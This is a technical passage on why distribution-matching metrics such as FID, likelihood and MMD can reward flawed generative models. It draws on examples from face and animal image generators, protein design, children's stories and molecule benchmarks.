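One can also compute a separate FID for each condition and average the results. DeVries and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computation when there are many conditions and is unreliable when each has few images. *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) also averages a distance over prompts, but models the pictures for each prompt as a Gaussian. All these remedies compare only means and covariances. In fine-tuning, the energy-based method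 of Jelassi and colleagues avoids the shuffling problem by matching average features separately for each prompt.

### Ambiguous outputs that average out

A developer who wants half of a model's generated faces to be women's needs a classifier to count them. Classifiers usually return a probability for each face, and averaging these probabilities is convenient because the average changes smoothly during training. But the model can then reach the target average of 0.5 by generating only ambiguous faces, each of which the classifier scores at 0.5.

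Producing borderline outputs is an easy way to reach the target because of how the usual classifier calculates probabilities. It converts a raw score z into a probability f = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). A small change in z changes f at the rate f(1 − f), which is 0.25 when f is 0.5 and about 0.01 when f is 0.99. Altering a borderline face therefore moves the average about 25 times as much as altering a clear one by the same small amount in z. Once the average reaches 0.5, making faces clearer does not improve the match to the target.

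Published results fit this pattern. *Balancing Act* (2024) steers generated faces toward a chosen share of men and women, and it mostly changed the gender of faces near the classifier's decision boundary. *Debias Anything* (2026) tested a similar method on six images per prompt. Without steering, the model drew five men and one woman for "a face of a doctor", and six men for a firefighter. Steering turned two doctors and three firefighters into women, the ones whose scores were already closest to the boundary.

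Borderline cases can still be good pictures. The faces that *Balancing Act* converted looked natural, whereas assigning each face a gender in advance and forcing it to comply caused distortions. Still, an equal class balance doesn't imply equal quality. *Debias Anything* compares faces from its own method and *Balancing Act* at the same distance from the target balance. One man from *Balancing Act* has blurred, uneven skin and a distorted mouth, while the corresponding face from the newer method is clean. This is a small comparison by the newer method's developers.

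Counting verdicts instead of averaging probabilities rules out a set in which every face has a probability of exactly 0.5, but a set with half its faces at 0.49 and half at 0.51 would still pass. A stricter fix is to add a target of 0 for the average of f(1 − f), where f is a face's probability. This quantity is never negative, so an average of 0 forces every probability to be 0 or 1.

Researchers have studied a related problem in classifiers trained only on group shares, such as "half of these 100 pictures show foxes". *Learning from Label Proportions with Consistency Regularization* (2019) describes the usual loss, which compares the known share with the average predicted probability. A prediction of 0.5 for every picture therefore fits that group perfectly. But the paper also cites a theorem showing that, under certain assumptions, a classifier that predicts group shares well must also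 do well on single examples.

*Optimistic Rates for Learning from Label Proportions* (2024) shows that matching label proportions can select a less accurate classifier when none of the available classifiers is perfect. In its example, the selected classifier gets the overall proportions right, but its error rate on single examples is 33 percentage points higher than that of another available classifier. Training on many groups at least gives a classifier many different proportions to match, whereas a generator may have a single target for all its outputs.

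### Average data produce average outputs

Even if a model matches the data distribution perfectly for every prompt, its outputs will only be as good as the data. As with supervised fine-tuning, the model reproduces the mix of good and bad examples it learned from, including any wrong labels.

A distribution-matching objective penalizes a model even for improving on the data. Suppose 20% of the essays in a dataset are excellent, 60% are passable and 20% are poor. A model that wrote only the excellent essays, in the same relative proportions as in the data, would have a KL(p ‖ data) of ln 5, or about 1.61. Its KL(data ‖ p) would be infinite, because it would never write the other 80%. Further training to match the data would bring back the passable and poor essays. Lee and Kim use the term "sign reversal" for a similar effect in image models, when a change that improves individual pictures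 also increases the Fréchet distance.

### High likelihood from a model that mostly produces noise

Developers often check the result of supervised fine-tuning by measuring the probability, or likelihood, of examples held out from training. This is a more demanding comparison than matching a few averages, but a model can do well on it even if almost all its outputs are worthless. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, give a simple argument, which they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Take a good model g and mix it with white noise n, so that only 1% of the outputs come from g:

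p(x) = 0.01·g(x) + 0.99·n(x).

The noise term can't be negative, so p(x) is at least 0.01·g(x), and

log p(x) ≥ log g(x) − ln 100.

The mixture therefore loses at most ln 100, or about 4.61 nats, on any picture. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so the loss is at most 0.0015 nats per number. Theis and colleagues note that the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats for pictures of this size. Ranking by likelihood could therefore place the mixture above models that produce far better pictures, even though 99 of every 100 pictures from the mixture are noise.

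The opposite mixture is just as easy to build. Replacing the noise with a component that returns training pictures with imperceptible changes makes 99% of the outputs look real, and again lowers the log-likelihood by at most 4.61 nats. Sample quality is largely independent of likelihood.

Theis and colleagues add that the noisy mixture could still be useful for filling in a missing part of a real picture. The visible part is so improbable as noise that nearly all of the prediction comes from the good model. Likewise, if a language model were such a mixture, a few words of real text would be enough for the good component to dominate its predictions. Its loss on the rest of that text would then be a poor guide to what it writes from scratch.

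Maximizing likelihood can unintentionally produce something similar to the noisy mixture when the model is too simple for the data. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with models that spread their outputs evenly over a rectangle. A rectangle that leaves out an example gives it a probability of zero, so the best fit is the smallest rectangle that contains every example. If the data fill two small squares in opposite corners of a large one, each with sides a tenth as long, the best fit is the large square, and 98% of the outputs fall outside the small ones.

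The choice of distance determines which error such a model makes. Theis and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to data in several clusters. Maximizing likelihood spread the curve over the empty space between clusters, while minimizing an MMD fitted one cluster well and missed the rest. Large neural networks are much more flexible than rectangles and bell curves, which reduces the problem, but Hanneke and colleagues point out that it doesn't eliminate it.

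### What a close match would guarantee

A defender of distribution matching can reply that most of these examples involve a poor match, and that a sufficiently close match does limit bad outputs. The reply relies on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set A of outputs:

TV(p, t) = max |p(A) − t(A)|.

Let A be the set of all bad answers to a prompt. If the total variation distance between the model and the data for that prompt is at most ε, then

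p(bad) ≤ data(bad) + ε.

If the total variation distance between the model's answers and the data is at most ε = 0.01, and 2% of the answers in the data are bad, then at most 3% of the model's answers are bad. This holds for any definition of "bad", including one proposed after training. The coin and the bell curve are not a counterexample, because their total variation distance is 1, the maximum. Nor are shuffled answers, because the bound applies to each prompt separately. Only the argument about average data still holds, because the bound limits how much worse the model can be than the data, not how bad the data can be.

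When the data contain no bad outputs at all, likelihood offers a similar guarantee. If a share s of the model's outputs is bad, only 1 − s of its probability is left for good ones, and KL(data ‖ p) must be at least −ln(1 − s). Turned around, this means that the bad share is at most

1 − exp(−KL(data ‖ p)).

A divergence of 0.01 nats allows at most 1% bad outputs. A divergence of 4.61 nats allows 99%, as in the mixture with noise.

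*Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) shows that training alone can limit invalid outputs if every training example is valid and the true distribution is among the candidate models. Under these assumptions, with high probability, the candidate with the highest likelihood on the training examples produces invalid outputs at most a fraction ε of the time. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, and nobody has to inspect any outputs.

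They also prove that no method that selects from the candidates can generally work with far fewer examples. With 1/(8ε) examples or fewer, which is 125,000 for a limit ε of one in a million, every such method has some case in which it exceeds the limit at least a quarter of the time. A fine-tuning dataset often has only one answer per prompt, so a guarantee for each prompt would depend on the model generalizing correctly from other prompts.

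### Why the usual metrics don't certify it

To use these bounds, a developer has to know how close the match is, and the usual metrics don't put an upper limit on total variation. Two distributions can have a Fréchet distance of zero and a total variation of 1, as the coin example shows. The total variation between two sets of features can't exceed that between the outputs, so a close match in feature space doesn't limit the number of bad outputs. Supervised loss differs from the KL divergence by an unknown amount that depends on the data, so the same loss could reflect a perfect match or a poor one.

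A Gaussian-kernel MMD responds weakly to rare failures. If a model matches the data except that a fraction ε of its outputs are garbage, its squared MMD is ε² times the squared MMD between the garbage and the data. With a kernel that never exceeds 1, the squared MMD is at most 2, so 1% garbage raises it to at most 0.0002. Sampling error can easily hide a difference that small.

Total variation (TV) is also difficult to estimate directly for complex outputs. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) instead estimates it by training a classifier to distinguish real outputs from generated ones. With equal numbers of both, the best possible classifier has an error rate of (1 − TV)/2, so a TV of 0.01 corresponds to 49.5% errors. A trained classifier may miss differences that the best one would use, so a high error rate can mean either that the distributions match well or that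 the classifier is weak.

Total variation also counts differences that don't affect quality. If a model added the same invisible pattern to perfect pictures, their total variation distance from ordinary photographs could be 1. The upper bound on the share of bad pictures would then be 100%, even though none of them were bad.

Inspecting outputs is a more direct way to limit the rate of bad ones. Hanneke and colleagues note that confirming a bad rate of at most ε takes roughly (1/ε)·log(1/δ) checks, where δ is the accepted risk of a wrong conclusion. If 299 randomly chosen outputs are all good, one can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are bad. Confirming a limit of one in a million would take about 3 million good outputs in a row. These checks require no reference data or feature network, but they require a reliable judgment of each output.

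How small ε needs to be depends on how much harm a bad output can do and how many outputs people will use. Over a million outputs, an ε of 0.001 allows 1,000 more bad ones than the data's own rate would produce. Even if the data contain no bad outputs and the model produces one per million, a million independent outputs have a 63% chance of including at least one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. If one answer in 10,000 were harmful, a test of 1,000 answers would miss the problem about 90% of the time, but a model giving a billion answers a day would give 100,000 harmful ones.

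The failures may also be concentrated on a few prompts. If an ε of 0.001 holds only on average over prompts, one prompt in a thousand could fail every time.

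## Image generators with excellent Fréchet scores and flawed pictures

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, lowered the FID of a face generator by two thirds without changing the generator. They had trained the generator, a StyleGAN2, on a collection of face photographs called FFHQ. A random sample of 50,000 generated faces had an FID of 5.30. They then generated 250,000 faces and looked for a set of 50,000 with a lower FID.

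To find it, they gave each face i a weight wᵢ, at first the same for all, and computed the weighted mean μ and covariance C of the Inception features fᵢ:

μ(w) = Σ wᵢfᵢ / Σ wᵢ

C(w) = Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − μ(w))(fᵢ − μ(w))ᵀ / Σ wᵢ

FID depends on the generated pictures only through these two statistics, so one can calculate how a small change in any weight would affect it. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues adjusted all the weights to lower FID, typically about 100,000 times. They then drew 50,000 faces, allowing repeats, with the final weights as probabilities. The new set had an FID of 1.78.

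A drop that large would normally count as a breakthrough and be obvious in the pictures, but there was no clear visible improvement. Visible artifacts were about as common in the tenth of faces with the highest weights as in the tenth with the lowest. This is expected because two faces with identical feature values get equal weights, even if one has a distorted mouth.

### Why the Inception features allow it

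Inception is a network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. FID uses the features from the layer just before Inception's class scores, and each score is only a weighted sum of those features plus a constant. The mean and covariance of the features therefore largely reflect which classes the network assigns and which ones it assigns together.

FID relies on a classifier trained on ImageNet, which has no class for people or faces. In a portrait, the classifier responds to whatever else resembles one of its classes, such as a bow tie, a seat belt or a graduation cap. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues mapped which parts of generated portraits most influenced FID and found that, on average, they were outside the face. A set of portraits can therefore get a lower FID by matching how often seat belts seem to appear in the real images, regardless of how the faces look.

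In one test, researchers selected generated faces so that each class was the classifier's top choice as often as it was for real photographs. This alone lowered FID from 5.30 to 4.70. Matching more of each picture's likely classes achieved most of the full method's reduction.

They also measured the selected faces with other feature networks. With ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, the Fréchet distance fell by 37%. With CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, it fell only about 4%, from 2.76 to 2.64. The selection may have improved the faces slightly, but most of the gain in FID was specific to networks trained on ImageNet classes.

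Comparing more than the mean and covariance of the Inception features would not have exposed the problem, because even an MMD with a Gaussian kernel fell by 88% on those features. The selected faces were closer to the photographs in everything the features measure.

### Two face generators with similar FIDs

Ordinary training can also unintentionally lower a generator's FID without a matching improvement in its pictures. StyleGAN2 and Projected FastGAN are both GANs, in which a generator is trained to produce pictures that pass as real to a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Projected FastGAN's discriminator uses features from an ImageNet classifier. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared the two models at roughly equal FID and similar variety. Projected FastGAN's faces had many more distortions, and StyleGAN2's distance in CLIP features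 was about 40% lower. They believe the pretrained discriminator led Projected FastGAN to reproduce the ImageNet-like aspects of the photographs, which gave it a lower FID than the quality of its pictures warranted.

Veeramacheneni, Wolter and colleagues (2023) repeated both experiments in *Fréchet Wavelet Distance*. Their selection of faces cut FID by about 50%, but reduced the distance in the features of DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled pictures, by only about 2%. For the comparison of generators, they added a second set of celebrity photographs, CelebA-HQ, and the model DDGAN. They also retrained the Inception network to recognize facial attributes and recomputed the distance with its new features.

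| Photographs | Generator | FID | Distance, Inception retrained on faces | Distance, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ | Projected FastGAN | 4.11 | 2.20 | 593 |
| FFHQ | StyleGAN2 | 4.28 | 0.90 | 420 |
| CelebA-HQ | Projected FastGAN | 6.36 | 5.60 | 686 |
| CelebA-HQ | DDGAN | 7.64 | 3.15 | 200 |

Retraining the feature network reversed the ranking on both sets, although the pictures, the network's design and the formula stayed the same. In a user study on CelebA-HQ, the error rate was 32.5% for DDGAN and 20% for Projected FastGAN. A higher error rate means the generated pictures look more realistic.

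However, a newer feature network doesn't always correct the ranking. On photographs of crops, the DINOv2 distance was also lower for Projected FastGAN (172, against 233 for DDGAN), although people found DDGAN's pictures slightly more realistic. Retraining Inception on the crop photographs didn't help either, because there were only 3,600 of them.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues consider FID dependable for spotting failed training runs and following the progress of a single run. Its value is doubtful for comparing two generators that differ in design or training, which is when researchers most often quote it.

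### Fréchet distance as a training loss

A more demanding test is to train a generator to minimize the Fréchet distance directly. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, found a practical way to do this. The obstacle had been the large sample that FID requires. A training batch has about 1,000 pictures, and working out how to change 50,000 at every step would take too much computation. Earlier attempts estimated the distance from one batch, which gave a very noisy signal.

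Yang and colleagues use more pictures to compute the distance than to update the generator. In one version, a queue holds the features of the last 50,000 generated pictures. At each step, the generator makes 1,024 new pictures, and their features replace the oldest in the queue. The method computes the distance over the whole queue, but treats the older features as fixed and calculates only how changes to the new pictures would reduce it. Unlike methods that use FID as a reward in reinforcement learning, it carries this calculation back through the pixels to the generator's weights.

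The other version replaces the queue with running averages. If m is the batch's mean feature vector and S is its average of φφᵀ, where φ is the feature vector of one picture, each step computes

μ_new = β·μ_old + (1 − β)·m

M_new = β·M_old + (1 − β)·S

and recovers the covariance as M_new − μ_new·μ_newᵀ. With β = 0.999, each batch contributes a thousandth of the new average. The real photographs enter only through a mean and a covariance computed beforehand, so the generator never receives a verdict on a single picture or an example to copy.

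The smallest version of pMF, a model that generates an ImageNet picture in one step, had an FID of 3.31 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with the distance estimated from the current batch alone worsened the FID to 3.84. Using a queue of 50,000 brought it down to 0.89, and using the running average brought it down to 0.81. The largest version reached 0.72 after longer training.

FID on ImageNet is usually computed by comparing pictures with the training photographs. The validation photographs, a separate set of real ones, have an FID of 1.68, so the generated pictures scored better than real photographs.

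The training also made a model faster, which no selection of pictures could do. Yang and colleagues took JiT, which normally needs 50 steps per picture, and ran it in just one. At first the results were useless, with an FID of 292 for the medium-sized version. Fine-tuning on the Fréchet distance lowered this to 0.77 and produced recognizable pictures. It required no discriminator and no slower teacher model, which the method of Yin and colleagues uses.

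Part of the gain in FID came from greater variety in the generated pictures. Researchers often measure precision, the share of generated pictures whose features fall in the region occupied by real ones, and recall, the share of real pictures whose features fall in the region occupied by generated ones. When the largest pMF model's FID fell from 2.29 to 0.72, its recall rose from 0.59 to 0.68 and its precision fell from 0.80 to 0.76. The validation photographs have a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.75, so the fine-tuned model came closer to real photographs on both measures, even though its precision fell.

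### The same pictures in six feature spaces

To find out how much of the improvement was specific to Inception, Yang and colleagues measured the distance in six feature spaces. Raw distances differ by orders of magnitude between networks, so they divided each one by the distance for real validation photographs:

ratio = FD(generated, training) / FD(validation, training).

A ratio of 1 means that the generated pictures are as far from the training photographs as other real photographs are. The paper's summary measure is the average of six such ratios, one each for Inception, DINOv2, CLIP, ConvNeXt (a newer image classifier), MAE (which learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures) and SigLIP (which, like CLIP, learned from pictures and text).

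The small pMF model was fine-tuned separately on several of these spaces. The last row of the table combines three of them, and CLIP was not used for training in any row.

| Feature space used for training | FID | DINOv2 ratio | CLIP ratio | Average of six ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3.31 | 10.13 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 7.52 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 4.93 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
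| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 2.11 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 5.30 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 4.27 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.65 | 9.81 | 4.20 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training on Inception cut FID by three quarters but the CLIP ratio by only a tenth. Training on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP made FID worse than the base model's, yet Yang and colleagues judged that these models produced better-structured objects than the model with the best FID. Every kind of training lowered the CLIP ratio, so matching statistics in one space also brought some improvement in a space not used for training.

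In other runs, FID and the six-space average moved in opposite directions. With a queue of 500,000 pictures instead of 50,000, FID still improved from the base model's 3.31 to 1.22, but the average ratio rose from 13.70 to 17.67. Yang and colleagues attribute this to stale features, because many pictures in such a long queue come from much earlier versions of the model. But age can't be the whole explanation, because the features in that queue are about 240 training steps old on average, while a running average with β = 0.999 has an average age of about 1,000 steps and gave much better results.

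JiT's FID also improved while its average ratio worsened when training used Inception alone. The largest version's FID fell from 1.97 to 0.72, while its average ratio rose from 7.66 to 10.18. This compares a model that takes 50 steps with one that takes a single step, so some loss of quality would be unsurprising, but FID did not reflect any. Training on three spaces lowered the average ratio to 2.65, with an FID of 0.75.

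Yang and colleagues also deliberately pushed the small pMF model too far, using 100 times the usual learning rate. This run also optimized the Inception Score, an older measure that is high when the classifier is confident about each picture and the pictures cover many classes. The pictures had unnatural colors and obvious artifacts, and the average ratio reached 50.66, but their FID was 2.09, better than the base model's.

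### What people preferred

The six-space average could also have blind spots, so Yang and colleagues asked people to compare pictures. For each vote, a person saw two grids of nine pictures from the same ImageNet class, without being told where they came from, and chose the grid with the higher visual fidelity or declared a tie. Seventeen people cast 2,929 valid votes.

For all three families of generators, people preferred the fine-tuned model to its base model. Both models started from the same random noise, so voters compared corresponding pictures. Matching the statistics of a whole set had therefore improved individual pictures, though no one rated any during training. But people preferred real photographs to every generator, including the best one, the largest pMF model after fine-tuning, even though its FID of 0.77 was less than half that of the photographs.

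The fine-tuned models in this study were all trained on SigLIP, Inception and MAE together. The votes support that combination but don't show whether people would also prefer the models tuned on Inception alone. The question was about fidelity, so the study doesn't measure variety either.

### Noise that lowers FID, and a proposed remedy

*AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the plainest demonstration that Inception features can miss a visible flaw. The researchers kept the small pMF model fixed and optimized a single pattern of noise to add to all its pictures. The noise was clearly visible, yet it improved FID from 3.31 to 2.56.

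The corresponding problem in training has been called "Fréchet hacking", by analogy with reward hacking. In one run with the smallest JiT model, the Inception ratio improved by 29.4% between steps 50,000 and 75,000 while the CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5%, so a developer watching only FID would have kept training.

Adding more fixed feature networks narrows the gap, but the generator can still drift toward flaws that none of them detect. Gao and colleagues therefore add a feature network that changes during training. They alternate between updating the generator to reduce the Fréchet distance in all the feature spaces and updating the extra network to increase the distance in its own, which brings out the remaining differences. This resembles a GAN, except that the second network supplies features for comparing whole sets of pictures instead of scoring each picture.

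The extra network could increase the distance without capturing anything new about the pictures, because multiplying all its features by a constant c multiplies the distance by c². The method prevents this by continually normalizing the features so that those of real photographs have mean zero and a covariance close to the identity matrix.

The table below shows the results for the smallest JiT model. All rows include the distances in SigLIP, Inception and MAE features, and the last column averages the ratios for the three networks not used in training (ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP).

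| Fine-tuning | FID | Average of six ratios | Average of three unused ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fixed spaces | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| Three fixed spaces, longer training | 1.71 | 7.70 | 8.63 |
| One more space, also fixed | 1.62 | 11.02 | 8.71 |
| One more space, adapting | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |
| One more space, adapting without rescaling | 10.69 | 58.50 | 40.54 |

Neither the feature space of a fixed extra network nor longer training helped by itself, which rules out the simplest alternative explanations. The gain was smaller for models that already did well. For the largest pMF model, the average of the unused ratios fell only from 2.69 to 2.50, while real photographs would score 1. The main experiments use automatic measures and example pictures but no human votes, and the method still compares only means and covariances.

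### When better pictures raise FID

In other cases, the features correctly detect a real change, but people like the change. Lee and Kim studied Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, with captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Raising the number of denoising steps, which reduces the numerical error in each picture, increased both the average ImageReward score and the FID against the COCO photographs. Stronger guidance did the same.

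To locate the increase, they split the Fréchet distance into parts. It equals the smallest average squared distance that points must travel to reshape the first bell-shaped cloud of features into the second. Each movement has a component along each of the 2,048 perpendicular directions of the feature space, and the squares of these components add up to the square of the distance moved. Each direction therefore accounts for a definite part of the Fréchet distance.

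At 50 steps FID was 14.6. One direction accounted for 24% of that score and 66% of the increase between 15 and 50 steps. To interpret this direction, Lee and Kim used CLIP to rank the COCO photographs on 24 concepts. The best fit was composition simplicity, which is how far a picture shows a single clean subject instead of a cluttered scene. Stable Diffusion's scenes were simpler than those in the COCO photographs, and they became simpler still with more steps.

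The two-thirds figure is a share of the net increase, after many small decreases along other directions offset part of the rise. The label is approximate, because a direction built from composition simplicity alone accounts for only 39% of the increase. ImageReward, a reward model, may also give simple compositions higher scores.

The effect depends on the photographs used for comparison. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) repeated the experiment with six reference sets. They found that FID rose with the number of steps for COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet but fell for two sets of faces, while the sixth set, MJHQ-30K, lay in between. Lee and Kim later showed that the extra steps moved the average features in a similar direction in all six cases, which brought the pictures closer to the face photographs and farther from COCO.

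Lee and Pak relate the difference to how tightly each reference set clusters in feature space. FID tracked precision most closely for the tightly clustered face sets, but for COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet it tracked recall, which can fall as individual pictures get better. In their statistical model, clustering explains 71% of the variation between sets in how FID responds to extra steps. With only six sets, this is suggestive at best, and the pattern is imperfect, since COCO is slightly more clustered than MJHQ-30K but its FID rose more clearly. The generated pictures also differed between sets because each set came with its own captions.

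### Telling the two explanations apart

A good FID for flawed pictures, or a bad one for good pictures, can mean that the features miss something or that the reference set isn't what people want. Changing only the features or only the reference set helps to separate these two causes.

For Projected FastGAN, changing the feature network while keeping the same reference photographs reversed the ranking, so the problem was in the Inception features. The pMF model tuned on SigLIP is a similar case. Its pictures looked better than the base model's but its FID was worse, while its distance from the same ImageNet photographs fell in most of the other feature spaces.

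For Stable Diffusion, the evidence suggests that the discrepancy comes from the reference set. Lee and Pak found that the trend depended on the reference set even when they used DINOv2 features or replaced the Fréchet distance with KID. Lee and Kim found that composition simplicity dominated the largest part of the distance in DINOv2 features too. Better features would not remove the discrepancy, because a set of simple pictures differs from a set of cluttered photographs. The remedy of Gao and colleagues could make it worse, since the extra network learns to bring out any remaining differences, including ones that people prefer.

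The choice of reference pictures matters just as much when the Fréchet distance is a training loss. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 to match the statistics of 3 million web photographs, and another to match those of 60,000 stylized pictures made with GPT-4o. In their examples, the first model's pictures tend to look like photographs and the second's like illustrations.

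Lee and Pak recommend measuring FID against tightly clustered sets such as FFHQ, where it follows the quality of single pictures more closely. This helps little with a model meant to draw street scenes. For open-ended subjects, they suggest reporting FID along with a description of how the reference set is spread out. Readers then learn about the problem, but not which pictures are flawed.

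## Matching target statistics in animal pictures, proteins, molecules and prose

Training on a Fréchet distance matches thousands of feature statistics at once. Smith and colleagues instead set targets for a few properties and also looked at what happened to individual outputs. They did this for one model of animal pictures, two of proteins and one that writes children's stories.

### Six wild animals in equal shares

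The picture model, TarFlow, turns random noise into an image through reversible steps, so one can compute the exact probability of any picture. It was trained on photographs of animal faces in three classes: cats, dogs and wildlife. The wildlife photographs show six kinds of animal, and Smith and colleagues wanted the model to generate all six equally often. The language model GPT o5-mini labeled each picture as one of the six or as "none", with occasional mistakes.

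| Animal | Training photographs | Pictures before tuning | Pictures after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 26.2% | 35.9% | 22.5% |
| Tiger | 22.5% | 12.6% | 8.5% |
| Wolf | 9.0% | 4.0% | 17.5% |
| Fox | 9.3% | 2.6% | 15.7% |
| Leopard | 20.0% | 27.0% | 16.7% |
| Cheetah | 12.9% | 17.5% | 10.9% |
| None of these | 0.1% | 0.3% | 8.3% |

With the relax loss, the total variation distance from equal shares fell from 0.306 to 0.101. The shares of wolves and foxes came close to the target of 16.7%, but tigers, which were already too rare, became rarer.

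The last row is the most troubling because some of its pictures showed house cats or dogs, which don't belong in the wildlife class. The distance of 0.101 doesn't fully reflect these pictures. If "none" counted as a seventh class with a target of zero, the distance calculated from the shares in the table would be about 0.15.

The training targets didn't single these pictures out either, because they covered only five of the six animals. The remaining sixth of the pictures was meant to be cheetahs, but dogs met the targets equally well because both animals count as zero on all five measured properties. An exact exponential tilt would have kept about 50 cheetahs for every picture labeled "none", so the share of "none" pictures would have stayed near 0.3%. The extra dogs and cats must therefore have come from the network's imperfect approximation of the tilt. Only the KL penalty specifically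 discouraged them, and its weight was 0.0001.

Smith and colleagues left out the sixth target because almost every picture from the base model showed one of the six animals. The other five shares therefore nearly determined the sixth, and including it would have made the estimate of α in the reward loss unstable. The relax loss doesn't use that estimate, so it could have included the sixth target.

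FID also worsened, from 15.9 to 21.0, though the reference sets differed. Smith and colleagues compared the base model with the original wildlife photographs, and the tuned model with the same photographs reweighted to equal shares, so that its new balance wouldn't count against it. Some of the increase may still reflect imbalance, because the tuned model hadn't quite reached equal shares. They attribute the increase to visible flaws in the pictures, which include animals from outside the class and faces that blend several species. In the random samples they print, the tuned model has more poor pictures than the base model. The reward loss caused no such damage, but it barely changed the animals' shares.

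### Proteins with more varied shapes

Protein generators usually sample with less random noise than their training implies because this makes more of the structures physically plausible, but it also makes them less varied. Genie2, a diffusion model, produces mostly helices and few of the strands common in nature. ESM3-open, a much larger model that builds structures by filling in masked pieces, has the same weakness. Smith and colleagues calibrated both models to match the histogram of helix and strand content in natural proteins.

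They measured the remaining mismatch by adding the KL divergences in both directions. It shrank nearly fivefold for Genie2 and about twofold for ESM3-open.

In the test of single structures, one AI model proposed eight amino acid sequences for each structure, and another predicted how each sequence would fold. A structure counted as a design failure if even the closest prediction deviated from it by more than 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometers). Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so the test measures agreement between models.

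Design failures became more common in both models after calibration, though only slightly in ESM3-open, which already had many. Doubling Genie2's sampling noise instead of calibrating it also made its proteins more varied, but 74% of them failed, compared with 14% after calibration. Raising the corresponding setting in ESM3-open gave a failure rate of 97%.

The reward loss produced a milder version of the same trade-off. It could handle only 15 of the 99 pairs of cutoffs, and it halved Genie2's mismatch with fewer failures than the relax loss. The trade-off plausibly arises because Genie2 builds strand-rich proteins less reliably than helical ones. If so, raising the share of strand-rich proteins would raise the overall failure rate even if no kind of protein got worse, as happened with the invented foxes and lions.

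### Children's stories about lawyers and pilots

Gemma-2-9B-IT, a language model with 9 billion parameters, wrote the stories. Women featured in 18% of its stories about lawyers, although they made up 41% of American lawyers in 2024. The target was equal numbers of women and men for each profession, rather than the real share.

Smith and colleagues defined imbalance as the difference between the numbers of men and women, divided by their sum. Asking for men and women "with roughly EQUAL PROBABILITIES" in the prompt reduced the imbalance, but much of it remained. They kept this request in the prompt and fine-tuned the model on eight professions at once, with 64 stories per profession in each training step. The relax loss left less than a third as much imbalance as the method of Khalifa and colleagues, but it moved the model farther from its starting point.

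The effect carried over only partly to professions outside the training set. Of six such professions, four became significantly more balanced and two became less balanced.

Smith and colleagues report no degradation in the stories and print four from each model as evidence. The tuned model's stories are about as simple and coherent as the base model's, but four stories are too few to rule out a modest decline. If one story in ten had become noticeably worse, a random sample of four would include none of them 66% of the time. The small size of the change is better evidence. Even the most heavily tuned model differed from the base model by less than 0.01 nats per token on average, so most of each story's wording was nearly as probable as before.

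### One extra carbon atom

Chemists often write a molecule as a line of text called a SMILES string. Ethanol, for example, is written CCO, for two carbon atoms and an oxygen, with the hydrogen atoms left out. Adding another C gives either CCCO, which is propanol, or CCOC, which is an ether.

*On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) describes AddCarbon, a deliberately trivial generator that learns nothing about chemistry. It picks a molecule from the training set, inserts one carbon at a random place in the text string that represents it, and keeps the result if it is a valid molecule that isn't in the training set.

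*GuacaMol* (2018) is a standard benchmark for molecule generators. Five of its tests measure how well a generator reproduces a set of known molecules. Three of them measure the shares of generated molecules that obey the rules of chemical bonding (validity), differ from one another (uniqueness), and don't appear in the training set (novelty). The fourth uses KL divergence to compare the distributions of basic molecular properties. The fifth uses the Fréchet ChemNet Distance, which applies the FID formula to features from a network trained to predict molecules' properties. The benchmark converts the last two results into scores, where 1 is the best.

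Hunter Heidenreich's *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation* reproduces the results. The table includes the two best trained generators (an LSTM and a VAE, both types of neural network) and a dummy that returns random training molecules.

| Test | Random training molecules | LSTM | VAE | AddCarbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 1.000 | 0.959 | 0.870 | 1.000 |
| Uniqueness | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
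| Novelty | 0.000 | 0.912 | 0.974 | 1.000 |
| KL divergence score | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Fréchet score | 0.929 | 0.913 | 0.863 | 0.871 |

On the Fréchet score, AddCarbon beat every trained generator except the LSTM. The novelty test detects a baseline that copies training molecules, but it only counts exact matches, so AddCarbon passes by adding one carbon atom to each copy.

The two distance scores correctly show that AddCarbon's molecules resemble the training set as a group, since each one is nearly a copy of a real molecule. The molecules may also be reasonable individually, unlike the noise images that matched ImageNet's statistics. But a chemist who already has the training set gains almost nothing from them, and none of the five tests measures that.

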